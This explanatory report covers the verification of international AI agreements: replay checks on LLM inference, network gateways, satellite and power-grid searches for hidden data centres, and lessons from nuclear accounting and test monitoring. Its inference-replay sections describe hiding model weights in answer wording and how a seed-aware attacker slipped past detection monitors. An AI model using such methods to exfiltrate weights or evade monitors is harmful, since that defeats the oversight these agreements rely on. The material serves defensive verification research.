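Raising the tolerance without checking more records greatly lowers the detection rate. Checking about three times as many records brings the rate back to 96% and keeps false alarms rare, because the gap between the expected numbers of mismatches with and without a violation grows faster than their random variation. But the table's figures depend on honest mismatches being independent. If an operator updated its software and forgot to log the change, thousands of honest records could fail together, and a tolerance of this size would not prevent an alarm.

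### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the same numbers added in a different order can give slightly different totals. A busy server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose the token it rated highest.

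The differences are usually too small to change the model's output. A model scores every possible next token, and a rounding error changes its choice only if the top two scores are nearly tied. *MarginGate* (2026) found that such changes were rare in the models it tested and happened at near-ties. But once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too, because each token depends on those before it (*LLM-42*, 2026).

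A verifier can keep one mismatch from causing others by feeding the recorded answer back into the model. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the recorded text so far, and the verifier compares the prediction with the recorded token. Models usually choose among likely tokens partly at random, so the operator must also log the seed, the number its software used to generate the random choices.

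### Measured mismatch rates

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, used this method on three language models with up to 30 billion parameters. They replayed honest runs from different chips and software, along with runs in which they had deliberately changed the model or its settings. Some of the changes saved computation by storing numbers with fewer bits, which an operator might do secretly to free chip time for undeclared work. The table gives the results for the model on which honest runs varied most:

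| How the operator ran the model | Tokens that matched the replay |
|---|---|
| Honest, same chip type and software as the verifier | Almost 100% |
| Honest, another chip type or work split across four chips | 97–98% |
| Honest, different inference software | 95% |
| Altered, with the model's working memory stored in 8 bits | 96% |
| Altered, with the weights stored in 4 bits | 93% |

One honest setup matched less often than one altered setup, so counting mismatches cannot separate honest setups from altered ones. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measured how far each recorded token fell short of the one the verifier would have chosen, and averaged this over many tokens. At false-alarm rates below 1% per batch of tokens, they could almost perfectly detect 4-bit weights from 1,000 tokens and the 8-bit memory from 10,000. They could not detect a small change in how randomly the model chose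 its tokens, even with 10,000, because honest runs on different chips varied too much. When the verifier and the operator used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect that change.

These results exclude honest runs on different inference software, which Karvonen and colleagues judged too different from the other runs to count as normal variation. An agreement would have to specify which inference software is allowed before anyone could measure a false-alarm rate, because flagging a run on different software is a false alarm if the rules permit that software and a correct detection if they don't.

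Karvonen and colleagues also tested five commercial services that offered the same public model. Three differed noticeably from the reference, but two of those used an older template for formatting prompts, which probably explained much of the difference. A verifier who treated the scores as proof of cheating might have accused both companies because of a formatting choice.

### From tokens to answers

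Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used replays against a different threat, in which hackers control a company's server and hide its model weights in the wording of ordinary answers. For one 30-billion-parameter model, their method limited undetected leaks to less than 0.5% of the information the answers could otherwise carry. They give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in their abstract but as 0.01% in their list of contributions. If the rate applies to each token independently, a 500-token answer from an honest server would contain a false flag 5% of the time at a rate of 0.01% and 99% of the time at 1%.

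Rinberg and colleagues' scores were also imperfectly calibrated, and about 0.1% of honest tokens received the most suspicious score possible. They added a second test, which checks whether the token was among the model's top choices before the random numbers were applied. They left users to decide how to combine the results for many tokens into an alarm.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, show how much that decision matters. Across four models, 0.40% to 1.75% of tokens from honest runs failed to match the replay, but 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch. When they raised an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method classed as dangerous, at least 98% of honest 250-answer sequences triggered a false alarm.

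Their alternative accumulates evidence from one answer to the next, much like the e-values in the power-meter tests. It gives more weight to mismatches that a near-tie cannot explain, and it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. None of the 1,000 honest sequences triggered an alarm, but the researchers built them by resampling a much smaller set of answers, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of request.

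An attacker who did not know the seed triggered an alarm every time, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to detect. In half of the 12 settings tested, the monitor caught none of these attacks within 250 answers. Hiding slowed the leak, and on one model the hidden attack leaked about a quarter as much information per token as the attack without the seed, but the monitor never detected it. This stronger attacker is the realistic one for an AI agreement, because the operator runs the server and would normally know the seed.

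Even a small tolerance can let a lot of information through. Cankaya and colleagues convert Rinberg and colleagues' limit to about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs running at full speed could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes the operator controls every answer. Checking more records would not expose the leak, because each answer would stay within the tolerance.

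### Replays that match exactly

The verifier would need no tolerance if honest replays always matched. Cankaya found that they do for most models, without slowing inference, if the operator logs five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how it divided the work among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests in each batch

Most of these rarely change, so the main extra work is recording one number for each batch. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

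Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. In a test on one part of a language model, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values. A verifier could therefore check answers without owning the operator's type of chip.

If replays were exact, one mismatch would be strong evidence that something was wrong, but the cause could be innocent. When Cankaya compared two versions of Nvidia's software, intermediate values inside the model differed by 1% to 5%, so an honest operator who logged the wrong version could fail every check. Faulty hardware might also corrupt an answer. The false-alarm rate would depend mostly on how well operators keep their logs, which nobody has measured. A verifier would need about 30,000 independent replays without a mismatch to show that fewer than one honest record in 10,000 fails.

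Cankaya tested only inference. Training more often uses operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order, though developers can choose repeatable versions. The evidence for exact replay is therefore weaker for the large training runs that many agreements would restrict than for the inference they would allow.

### Lessons from intrusion detection

A verifier could look for unusual patterns in the traffic instead of replaying records. Companies have long used this approach to find hackers in their networks, but false alarms have been a persistent problem. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) gives the example of a network that produces a million records a day, 20 of which belong to attacks. Even if the detector catches all 20, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 records adds about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 2% of alarms are real.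 For two-thirds of them to be real, the false-alarm rate must fall to one in 100,000.

Such a low rate is hard to reach because ordinary traffic varies so much. The mix of programs on a network, the length of connections and the volume of data can all change sharply within hours, so unusual traffic is often harmless. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding meaningful exceptions. They advised researchers to look for specific kinds of attack in settings they understand well.

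Better detectors have not eliminated false alarms. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic interviewed people who handle security alarms. The interviewees attributed most alarms to real events with a legitimate explanation, such as an employee doing something unusual but permitted. A more accurate sensor would still flag those events, and an analyst who knows the organisation has to explain them.

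Replay avoids part of this difficulty because the verifier doesn't need a model of normal traffic. The verifier only has to check whether the declared model would have given the recorded answer, whatever the customer asked. But the operator might run many programs besides language models, and each would need its own replay method.

### Limits on permitted traffic

An agreement can also reduce false alarms by restricting what may leave the data centre. Software has some freedom in how it labels and times the packets that carry messages across a network. An operator could use that freedom to send a hidden message, but labels and delays also vary for innocent reasons, so a verifier who only watched the traffic would have to guess whether a variation contained a hidden message.

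The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose removes most of that freedom. It overwrites the optional parts of each label with random numbers that the operator and verifier generate together, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Rules could also limit data that nobody can check by replay, such as temperature readings from the chips. Rinberg and colleagues' design blocks any answer that does not correspond to a logged request. A compliant operator would then be very unlikely to produce an unusual label or an unexplained file, so finding one would be much stronger evidence of a violation.

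Traffic between servers could also be limited. Training a model across many servers usually requires them to exchange far more data than serving customers does. Scher and Thiergart considered using network equipment to cap the bandwidth between chips, which would make some kinds of work impractical, not just suspicious. But it would also rule out lawful work that needs fast connections.

Hardware failures would still leave some ambiguity. From the failure rate in one of Meta's training runs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. An operator could fake some of them and encode information in where each answer breaks off. If the verifier treated every failure as suspicious, it would have about 96 false alarms a day. If it accepted the normal number of failures, the operator could send at most about a kilobit a day.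 That is enough for a short message, but transferring a one-terabyte model at that rate would take millions of years. Accepting the failures is clearly the better choice if the verifier's main concern is stolen or smuggled weights.

A tap at the edge cannot detect hidden work whose results don't leave over the network. An operator could secretly train a model and use it on site, or carry it out on a drive, without creating a false record. Cankaya and colleagues therefore assume physical monitoring of the site and recommend separate checks on how chip time is used, such as the energy budget.

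## Satellite images and grid power: searching for undeclared data centres

Meters, current probes and network taps work only in buildings that the verifier knows about. To find others, the verifier has to search a whole country from the outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five ways to do this without the suspected state's permission: satellite and aerial images, electricity data, customs records, financial records, and insiders who report what they know. Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement, less robust than their six main layers of verification.

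### Signs of a data centre from above

The research group Epoch AI maps large AI data centres from public sources. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that, in combination, distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- cooling units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building
- a row of backup generators, usually diesel
- an electrical substation nearby

Cooling equipment is the most useful sign that a data centre is used for AI, because a rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that air alone cannot remove that much heat, so liquid carries it to large equipment outdoors.

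Construction gives the verifier more time to notice a site. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and free images with ten-metre pixels can show cleared land. The study followed a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, from May 2024, five months before the company announced it. The May images showed two fenced yards and some storage units, which only someone who already knew about the project could have recognised as the start of a data centre.

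Satellite images reveal less once a site is finished. In its *Satellite Explorer*, Epoch AI judged that a Huawei building in Inner Mongolia was running in August 2026, partly because the cooling fans left coloured smears in the image, a sign that they were turning. Thermal cameras may show more directly whether a site is running. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can map heat with 3.5-metre pixels, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests trying such images on data centres. But heat shows only that a site is using energy, not what the energy is for. DataCentreNews UK reported that the satellite's owner, SatVu, also plans to monitor steel and cement works this way.

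### How big a hidden site must be

The Federation's study focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may sit inside ordinary buildings. Some training limits are far below what such a site could do. A thousand H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month while drawing roughly 2 megawatts, including servers and cooling. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, which use about as much electricity as 30 American homes. By contrast, completing a 10^27 FLOP run in three months would require around 320,000 H100s and 600 megawatts. Satellite searches therefore suit an agreement with a high limit much better than one with a low limit.

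Electricity data has a similar problem of scale. Based on Epoch AI's figures, 600 megawatts is about 1% of average power generation in France but only 0.05% in China, too little to stand out in national totals. The verifier would need records for individual substations or large customers, and Wasil and colleagues note that it might have to obtain them by espionage.

A data centre's power capacity is also hard to measure from above. Epoch AI counts cooling units and fans to estimate how much power a site's computers can use, and thinks 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook one type of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious external fans to count, yet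 can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

### Chips, transformers and other purchases

A hidden site needs equipment, so the verifier can also look for unexplained purchases. Wasil and colleagues suggest watching for imports of AI chips that far exceed what a region's declared data centres need, and asking banks to flag large orders. These records don't include equipment that a country makes for itself.

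Transformers and generators are a weaker clue because every large building project uses them. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a prediction that delivery times for Chinese-made transformers and generators will "lengthen mysteriously", which would be a sign that China is diverting them to its own sites. But a worldwide boom in data-centre construction would also lengthen delivery times.

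### Lawful sites that a search must clear

Ordinary data centres are the largest group of look-alikes. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) used public evidence to assemble an inventory of 9,946 data centres worldwide. They examined 451 possible AI sites, confirmed 181, and left the other 270 unresolved because a site can have AI chips without public evidence of them. They estimated the world's AI data-centre capacity in 2024 at 13.8 gigawatts, two-thirds of it in the United States.

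Narrower lists suggest roughly how many sites a search of one country might find. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) covers 2,132 American data centres, and Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, cites 633 large and hyperscale ones in China. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, compiled details of 775 outside the United States.

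| Type of site | Number |
|---|---|
| Data centres worldwide with public records | 9,946 |
| Data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts | 335 to 1,325 |
| Data centres in the United States | 2,132 |
| Large and hyperscale data centres in China, 2023 | 633 |
| Cryptocurrency mines identified by US officials | 137 |

The rows overlap and use different definitions, so they cannot be added. The count of mines covers only one country. No row includes factories, which a verifier would have to count for itself in the country it was searching.

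Satellite images can rule out some suspected sites. Trucks and loading bays around a large building, for example, suggest a warehouse. A cryptocurrency mine is harder to rule out, because it also runs racks of computers around the clock and has to get rid of the heat. Bitcoin mines use specialised chips that cannot train an AI model, so inspectors could identify one quickly from inside, but the chips are not visible in satellite images.

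### What detection rates exist

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. A year earlier the figure was about 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases, then uses images to study them, so neither figure is a detection rate for secret sites. It also concentrates on large, recent sites, so much of the missing 54% may be capacity it has not looked for. An operator hiding a data centre would not announce it, and the detection rate for such a site could be much lower than 46%.

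Epoch AI has not published a rate of false identifications either, but one of its searches shows how they could arise. While looking for part of a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park, its researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft sites. The extra sites were welcome additions to its map, but a verifier following up a tip about one secret building could easily suspect the wrong one.

Academic work also tends to start with known addresses. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used high-resolution images to check that each listed address matched a plausible building, and warned that the images might not show the newest sites yet. The Federation's study calls satellite images "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch" and describes automated detection as still mainly conceptual.

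*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a test of automated detection. AI models were given satellite images of squares 600 metres across and asked which type of infrastructure each contained. For data centres, the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 77.6%. This means there were about 58 misses and false identifications combined for every 100 data centres correctly identified.

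A real search would be harder. Every square in the test was centred on a known piece of infrastructure, such as an airport or substation, and the categories did not include warehouses, factories or cryptocurrency mines. The test therefore gives no false-alarm rate for a search of open country. Covering China would take about 27 million such squares. If a model wrongly flagged one in 1,000, there would be about 27,000 false alarms. Checking them by buying sharper images of the whole country would cost at least $140 million per pass, at the lowest price per square kilometre that the Federation quotes.

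Published models of covert AI projects rely on judgement instead of measured rates. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, includes a covert project with computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s. *AI 2040* estimates that other countries would very likely detect a project of that size, but it does not derive the probability from tests of any search method.

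### A two-stage search

The numbers in this example are invented because no measured rates exist. Suppose a country has 5,000 candidate sites, of which two are hidden AI data centres. The verifier first screens all of them with electricity records. This test flags 90% of violating sites and 5% of lawful ones. Analysts then order a new high-resolution image of each flagged site and look for cooling equipment, generators and a substation. The second test also flags 90% of violating sites, but only 2% of lawful ones, and its errors are independent of the first test's.

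| Stage | Violating sites remaining | Lawful sites remaining | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 2 | 4,998 | 0.04% |
| After electricity records | 1.8 | 250 | 0.7% |
| After satellite images | 1.6 | 5 | 24% |

The table contains fractions of a site because its figures are averages. The verifier begins with 5,000 candidates, orders images of about 252, and asks to inspect about seven. At $1,000 an image, photographing every candidate would cost $5 million. Doing the cheaper test first cuts the cost of this second stage to about $250,000.

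The second test multiplies the odds of a violation by 45 (90% divided by 2%), but about three-quarters of the sites on the final list are still lawful. Inspecting them is politically damaging, and a suspicious site can turn out to be lawful, as an American team found when it inspected a North Korean tunnel complex in 1999.

Two tests in a row also miss more violations than either would alone. Each hidden site has an 81% chance of failing both tests, so there is a 34% chance that at least one of the two hidden sites is missed. The verifier could instead inspect every site that either test flagged. Each hidden site would then have a 99% chance of being inspected, but the list would grow from seven sites to about 350, and analysts would need images of all 5,000 sites.

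The assumption of independence matters most for sites that resemble AI data centres. Suppose that 50 of the 250 lawful sites flagged by the electricity test are cryptocurrency mines or ordinary data centres, and that the image test flags 90% of those. The final list would contain about 51 sites instead of seven, and only 3% of them would be violations. A better second test would check for something that distinguishes AI data centres from mines and ordinary data centres, such as a record of AI chips arriving at the address.

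### How registration shrinks the list

An agreement could require operators to register their data centres and let inspectors confirm what each one does. If that accounted for 4,500 of the 5,000 candidates, and both hidden sites were among the remaining 500, the same two tests would leave 1.6 violating sites and 0.5 lawful ones. The share of violations on the final list would rise from 24% to 76% without any improvement in the tests:

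$$\frac{2\times0.9\times0.9}{2\times0.9\times0.9+498\times0.05\times0.02}\approx 76\%$$

Excluding registered sites from the search works only if their registrations are accurate. An operator who registered a secret AI data centre as an ordinary cloud facility would remove it from the search. The verifier would then have to rely on inspections and on meters installed at declared sites.

States can also register chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post from the institute behind the draft agreement, expects states to locate and track a very large percentage of existing AI chips when the agreement begins. If nearly every chip were tracked, a suspicious building would be less likely to contain a secret cluster, so the verifier could require stronger evidence before asking to enter.

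The register would have to be very accurate. The covert project imagined in *AI 2040* has only 0.25% of the world's computing power, and the scenario puts the world total at about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year for chips that break down, so a verifier that did not check what happened to discarded chips could lose track of more computing power in a year than the covert project needed.

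MIRI found that its draft would also have allowed an operator to train a model across many small, unregistered clusters connected by the internet, none of which a satellite would pick out. MIRI proposes basing the registration threshold on chip memory as well as computing power. It estimates that this would nearly double the cost of such a run and require five times as many clusters. Tens of thousands of sites would then need technicians, any of whom might report the project. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that an operator could keep all this secret, but its simulation modelled only how efficiently such a network could train a model and did not test how often anyone would discover it.

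## Nuclear material accounting: unexplained plutonium at Tokai

A chip register would resemble the accounts that nuclear inspectors have kept for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil uranium and plutonium to weapons, largely by comparing the amount a plant should hold with the amount it does hold. Where plutonium moves through a plant as liquid or powder, the two figures rarely match exactly. At two plants in Tokai, about 100 kilometres north of Tokyo, the gaps grew to 69 kg and 206 kg. The IAEA assumes 8 kg could be enough for a bomb, but it did not conclude from either gap that Japan had broken its agreement.

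### Book stock and measured stock

The operator of a nuclear plant periodically measures everything on site. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines "material unaccounted for" (MUF) as the stock that the books predict minus the stock that the operator finds:

$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments}) - \text{closing stock}$$

Shipments, measured waste and radioactive decay all count as reductions. A plant that started the year with 100 kg, received 500 kg and shipped 480 kg should have 120 kg left. If the operator finds 117 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

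In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, the operator can count the assemblies, so any difference from the records points to a mistake or a missing assembly. A plant that dissolves fuel or presses powder has to rely on weighing and chemical samples, which are never exact. Some plutonium also sticks to pipes, filters and the insides of machines, and the operator usually estimates this hold-up from a model, which is less accurate than measuring it directly. Inspectors therefore expect the records and measurements at such plants to differ even if nobody has taken anything.

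Repeating a measurement reduces the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones, such as those from a badly calibrated scale that errs in the same direction every time. Inspectors combine the errors in all four terms of the balance into one standard deviation, *σ*, which measures how far measurement error typically moves the result from zero when no material is missing. The IAEA's glossary lists an expected *σ* of 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for reprocessing (extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel) and 25% for a separate waste store.

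### The smallest loss a balance can reveal

If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an honest plant's balance will exceed 1.645*σ* only 5% of the time. A threshold at that point gives a false-alarm rate of 5% per balance. A real loss moves the whole curve up by the amount lost. For 95% of the shifted curve to lie above the threshold, its centre must be another 1.645*σ* higher, so the smallest loss that the balance reliably detects is

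$$L = 1.645\,\sigma + 1.645\,\sigma = 3.29\,\sigma$$

*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports that the IAEA once used this formula to describe what accounting could realistically detect. The agency's advisers had set the two error rates in the 1970s. The current glossary describes thresholds of 2*σ* or 3*σ* on either side of zero and gives 1% as a typical false-alarm rate.

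Because *σ* grows with the amount of plutonium a plant handles, the smallest loss that can be reliably detected is larger at large plants. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, according to *Addressing the Implications of the Japanese Fuel Cycle Through Transparency* (Nakhleh 1997). With an error of 1%, *σ* is 80 kg, and the smallest reliably detectable loss is 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated 246 kg, using a slightly lower throughput.

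The table shows how the choice of threshold affects one annual balance at Rokkasho:

| False-alarm rate per balance | Threshold | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 kg | 54% | 132 kg |
| 5% | 132 kg | 6% | 263 kg |
| 1% | 186 kg | 1.3% | 318 kg |

Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms in exchange for better detection, as airport travellers have since the September 2001 attacks. That would do little to help detect small losses at a plant this size. Even if inspectors accepted a false alarm every other year, they would miss an 8 kg loss almost half the time. Detecting 8 kg at the original error rates would require a *σ* of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of throughput.

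Taking stock more often helps more. If the plant balanced its accounts every month and the error stayed at 1% of that month's throughput, the smallest reliably detectable loss would fall to 22 kg. But with twelve tests a year at a 5% false-alarm rate, a plant with no theft would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors. A thief who took 8 kg over a year, less than 0.7 kg a month, would change each balance by only a tenth of a standard deviation. Inspectors therefore supplement the accounts with cameras and seals.

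### Plutonium in the glove boxes

The first Tokai plant made reactor fuel from plutonium powder. Its operator was PNC, a government-funded company. Soon after the plant started up in 1988, PNC noticed that unusually large amounts of powder were sticking inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. PNC and the American laboratory Los Alamos designed a system to measure the powder without opening the boxes, but its overall uncertainty was about 15%. By 1994, Lyman writes, 69 kg was unaccounted for. An uncertainty of 15% on that amount is about 10 kg, so even if all the missing plutonium was inside the equipment, the measurements could not rule out the theft of enough for a bomb.

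The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the glove boxes, remove the powder and measure it directly, but PNC resisted. The dispute became public only when the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, disclosed the gap in 1994. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* reported that the group asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure, and described the missing amount as enough for nine bombs. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported that Japanese officials confirmed on 10 May that about 70 kg had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes.

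PNC then agreed to shut the plant and recover the powder. It spent $100 million cleaning out the old glove boxes and installing new ones, and in November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for. The IAEA's goal was to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month, but the announcement came more than two years after the disclosure, and the remaining gap could still have been larger than 8 kg.

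### The 206 kg shortfall

The second plant began reprocessing spent fuel in 1977. Its gap was a shipper/receiver difference, the difference between two estimates of the plutonium in the same delivery. Power companies calculated how much plutonium their spent fuel contained with a computer model of their reactors, and the plant measured the plutonium after dissolving the fuel. On 28 January 2003, Japan's science ministry announced that the plant's total was 206 kg short but denied that anyone had illicitly removed plutonium, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn opened its report by saying that enough plutonium for 25 bombs was unaccounted for.

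UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* describes an investigation that had gone on for years. In 1996 the IAEA and Japan agreed to randomly sample the plant's liquid waste, and in 1998 the IAEA told Japan that its results differed from the operator's declarations. Further studies between 1997 and 2000, while the plant was shut, improved the operator's measurements. The article also reported that the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium.

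On 1 April 2003, the ministry published the final accounts in MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report on improvements to the plant's accounting:

| Where the plutonium went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Into liquid waste, bypassing the tank where the plant measured its input | 106 kg |
| Radioactive decay before the plant measured it | 29 kg |
| Stuck to discarded fuel casings and similar scrap | 12 kg |
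| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

The ministry blamed a computational error for the original figure, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The breakdown suggests a more basic problem, because more than half the shortfall was plutonium that left in the water used to wash a filter, a route the input measurement did not cover.

The remaining 59 kg was about 0.9% of all the plutonium processed, which MEXT considered reasonable given the errors in the measurements and reactor calculations. Whether that judgment was right depends on the type of error. Applying the 1% standard for reprocessing to the roughly 6,900 kg the plant had extracted gives a rough estimate of *σ*. If the error was systematic and ran in the same direction for 25 years, *σ* would be about 69 kg and a gap of 59 kg would be unremarkable. If each year's error was independent, the errors would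 partly cancel, *σ* would be about 14 kg, and the same gap would be more than four standard deviations from zero.

Lyman questioned how Japan could give such precise figures when plutonium in waste and fuel casings is so hard to measure. The objection is fair, because at the 25% error that the IAEA expects for a waste store, the 106 kg could easily be wrong by more than 20 kg. However, the IAEA had confirmed the revised figures, and it did not rely on the accounts alone. MEXT said it based its conclusion that there was no risk of diversion partly on cameras and seals, inspections, checks of the plant's design and visits to look for undeclared activity. The ministry also acknowledged that the correction had taken too long and promised to respond faster to any similar problem.

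### From discrepancy to non-compliance

The IAEA's glossary has separate terms for an unexplained signal and a broken agreement. A *discrepancy* is an inconsistency in the operator's records, or between those records and the state's reports or the inspectors' observations. Inspectors first look for an innocent cause. If they cannot find one, the IAEA may determine that declared material is missing. The IAEA classes a significant difference in a material balance as a possible *anomaly*, an unusual condition that might result from diversion or that prevents the IAEA from reaching a conclusion about the state. *Non-compliance* means that the state has violated its safeguards agreement.

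Follow-up can include questions to the state, more samples and, if the state's explanations are inadequate, a special inspection with wider access. After each inspection, usually within 60 days, the IAEA sends the state a statement listing any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved. An operator can therefore correct a faulty account before anyone makes a public accusation. Refusing access or tampering with the inspectors' equipment can also count as an anomaly, so an operator cannot avoid suspicion by withholding an explanation.

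Even a real loss may not be a violation. In 2005, accounting staff at the British reprocessing plant Thorp noticed an unusual shipper/receiver difference. A leaking pipe had spilled liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant. The alarm was correct, but it came about eight months after the leak began, and the operator needed another month to confirm the cause.

Lyman objects that the IAEA's reluctance to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations has let some persist for years or even decades. The fuel plant at Tokai supports that criticism, since PNC agreed to open its glove boxes only after the publicity. But an earlier accusation would probably have been wrong, because the plutonium turned out to be in the equipment. The IAEA could have avoided both the delay and the risk of a false accusation by setting a deadline for PNC to allow the measurement.

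### Counting chips and counting computation

Chips are like sealed fuel assemblies in that an inspector can check their serial numbers against a register and expect no discrepancies. Breakages and lost paperwork would cause some, but each would concern a particular chip that the inspector could ask the operator to produce.

Computation is more like plutonium powder, because the verifier has to estimate it from imperfect measurements. The energy budget that Kimpson and colleagues proposed is the closest equivalent to a material balance. At large computing sites, as at large reprocessing plants, a small percentage error would be a large absolute amount. If a verifier could measure a year's computing by 100,000 H100s with a standard deviation of 1%, that 1% would equal 1,000 chips running all year, enough for about twelve training runs of 10^24 FLOP. The smallest diversion the verifier could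 reliably detect would equal about 40 such runs.

An error of 1% would also be very hard to achieve. The IAEA derives its error estimates from years of paired measurements, in which an operator and an inspector measure the same item. Plutonium has a known decay rate, and reprocessing plants use much the same chemistry from year to year. By contrast, the energy an A100 used per 16-bit operation varied by a factor of two, depending on the data and memory use. New models and software keep changing what lawful work looks like, so a verifier's error estimates could be out of date within months.

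Kimpson's comparison of an alarm to a safeguards anomaly works well for how an alarm is followed up, but less well for the evidence behind it. An unfamiliar job can trigger his declared-work check even when no measurable quantity is missing, so there is no equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium for judging how serious the alarm is.

Computation is also harder to investigate afterwards. Plutonium stays somewhere until it decays, so PNC could recover powder from its glove boxes and the IAEA could sample waste that had left the process years earlier. A finished computation may leave nothing to recover, so an honest operator may be unable to explain an old alarm unless it kept the inputs and outputs and the verifier can confirm that they are genuine.

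## Nuclear test monitoring: the Kara Sea event of 1997 and the dispute over Lop Nor

Distant seismic stations may keep recordings of an underground nuclear explosion for decades, so experts can recheck an old alarm. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, relies heavily on such recordings. The treaty is not yet in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already has 307 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities in operation, according to its statement of 17 February (CTBTO, 2026).

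In 1997, US officials suspected Russia of a nuclear test after a small tremor that seismologists soon identified as an earthquake. In 2026, the United States accused China of a secret test in 2020, citing a tremor so weak that independent seismologists could not determine its cause.

### Detecting, locating and classifying a tremor

The ground is never still, so a station needs a threshold for separating signals from background noise. Its software divides the average strength of the shaking over a short recent period by the average over a longer one, and registers a detection when the ratio is high enough. A group of sensors can detect weaker signals than a single sensor because adding their recordings together strengthens a passing wave and partly cancels the noise (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*). Sixteen sensors improve the signal-to-noise ratio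 by up to a factor of four.

Earthquakes and explosions both send out P waves, which compress and stretch the ground, and slower S waves, which shake it from side to side. The delay between their arrivals grows with distance from the source, like the delay between lightning and thunder. Software combines detections from several stations to find a place and time that fits them all, and analysts review the result.

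If the location of an event does not rule out a nuclear test, analysts compare its P waves and S waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces relatively strong P waves, while the sliding rock in an earthquake produces relatively strong S waves. The contrast is clearest at high frequencies, which fade with distance, so analysts need a good recording from a fairly close station. This comparison cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from other explosions, such as mine blasts, but analysts can do so if leaked radioactive material reaches a detector.

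### More earthquakes below the threshold

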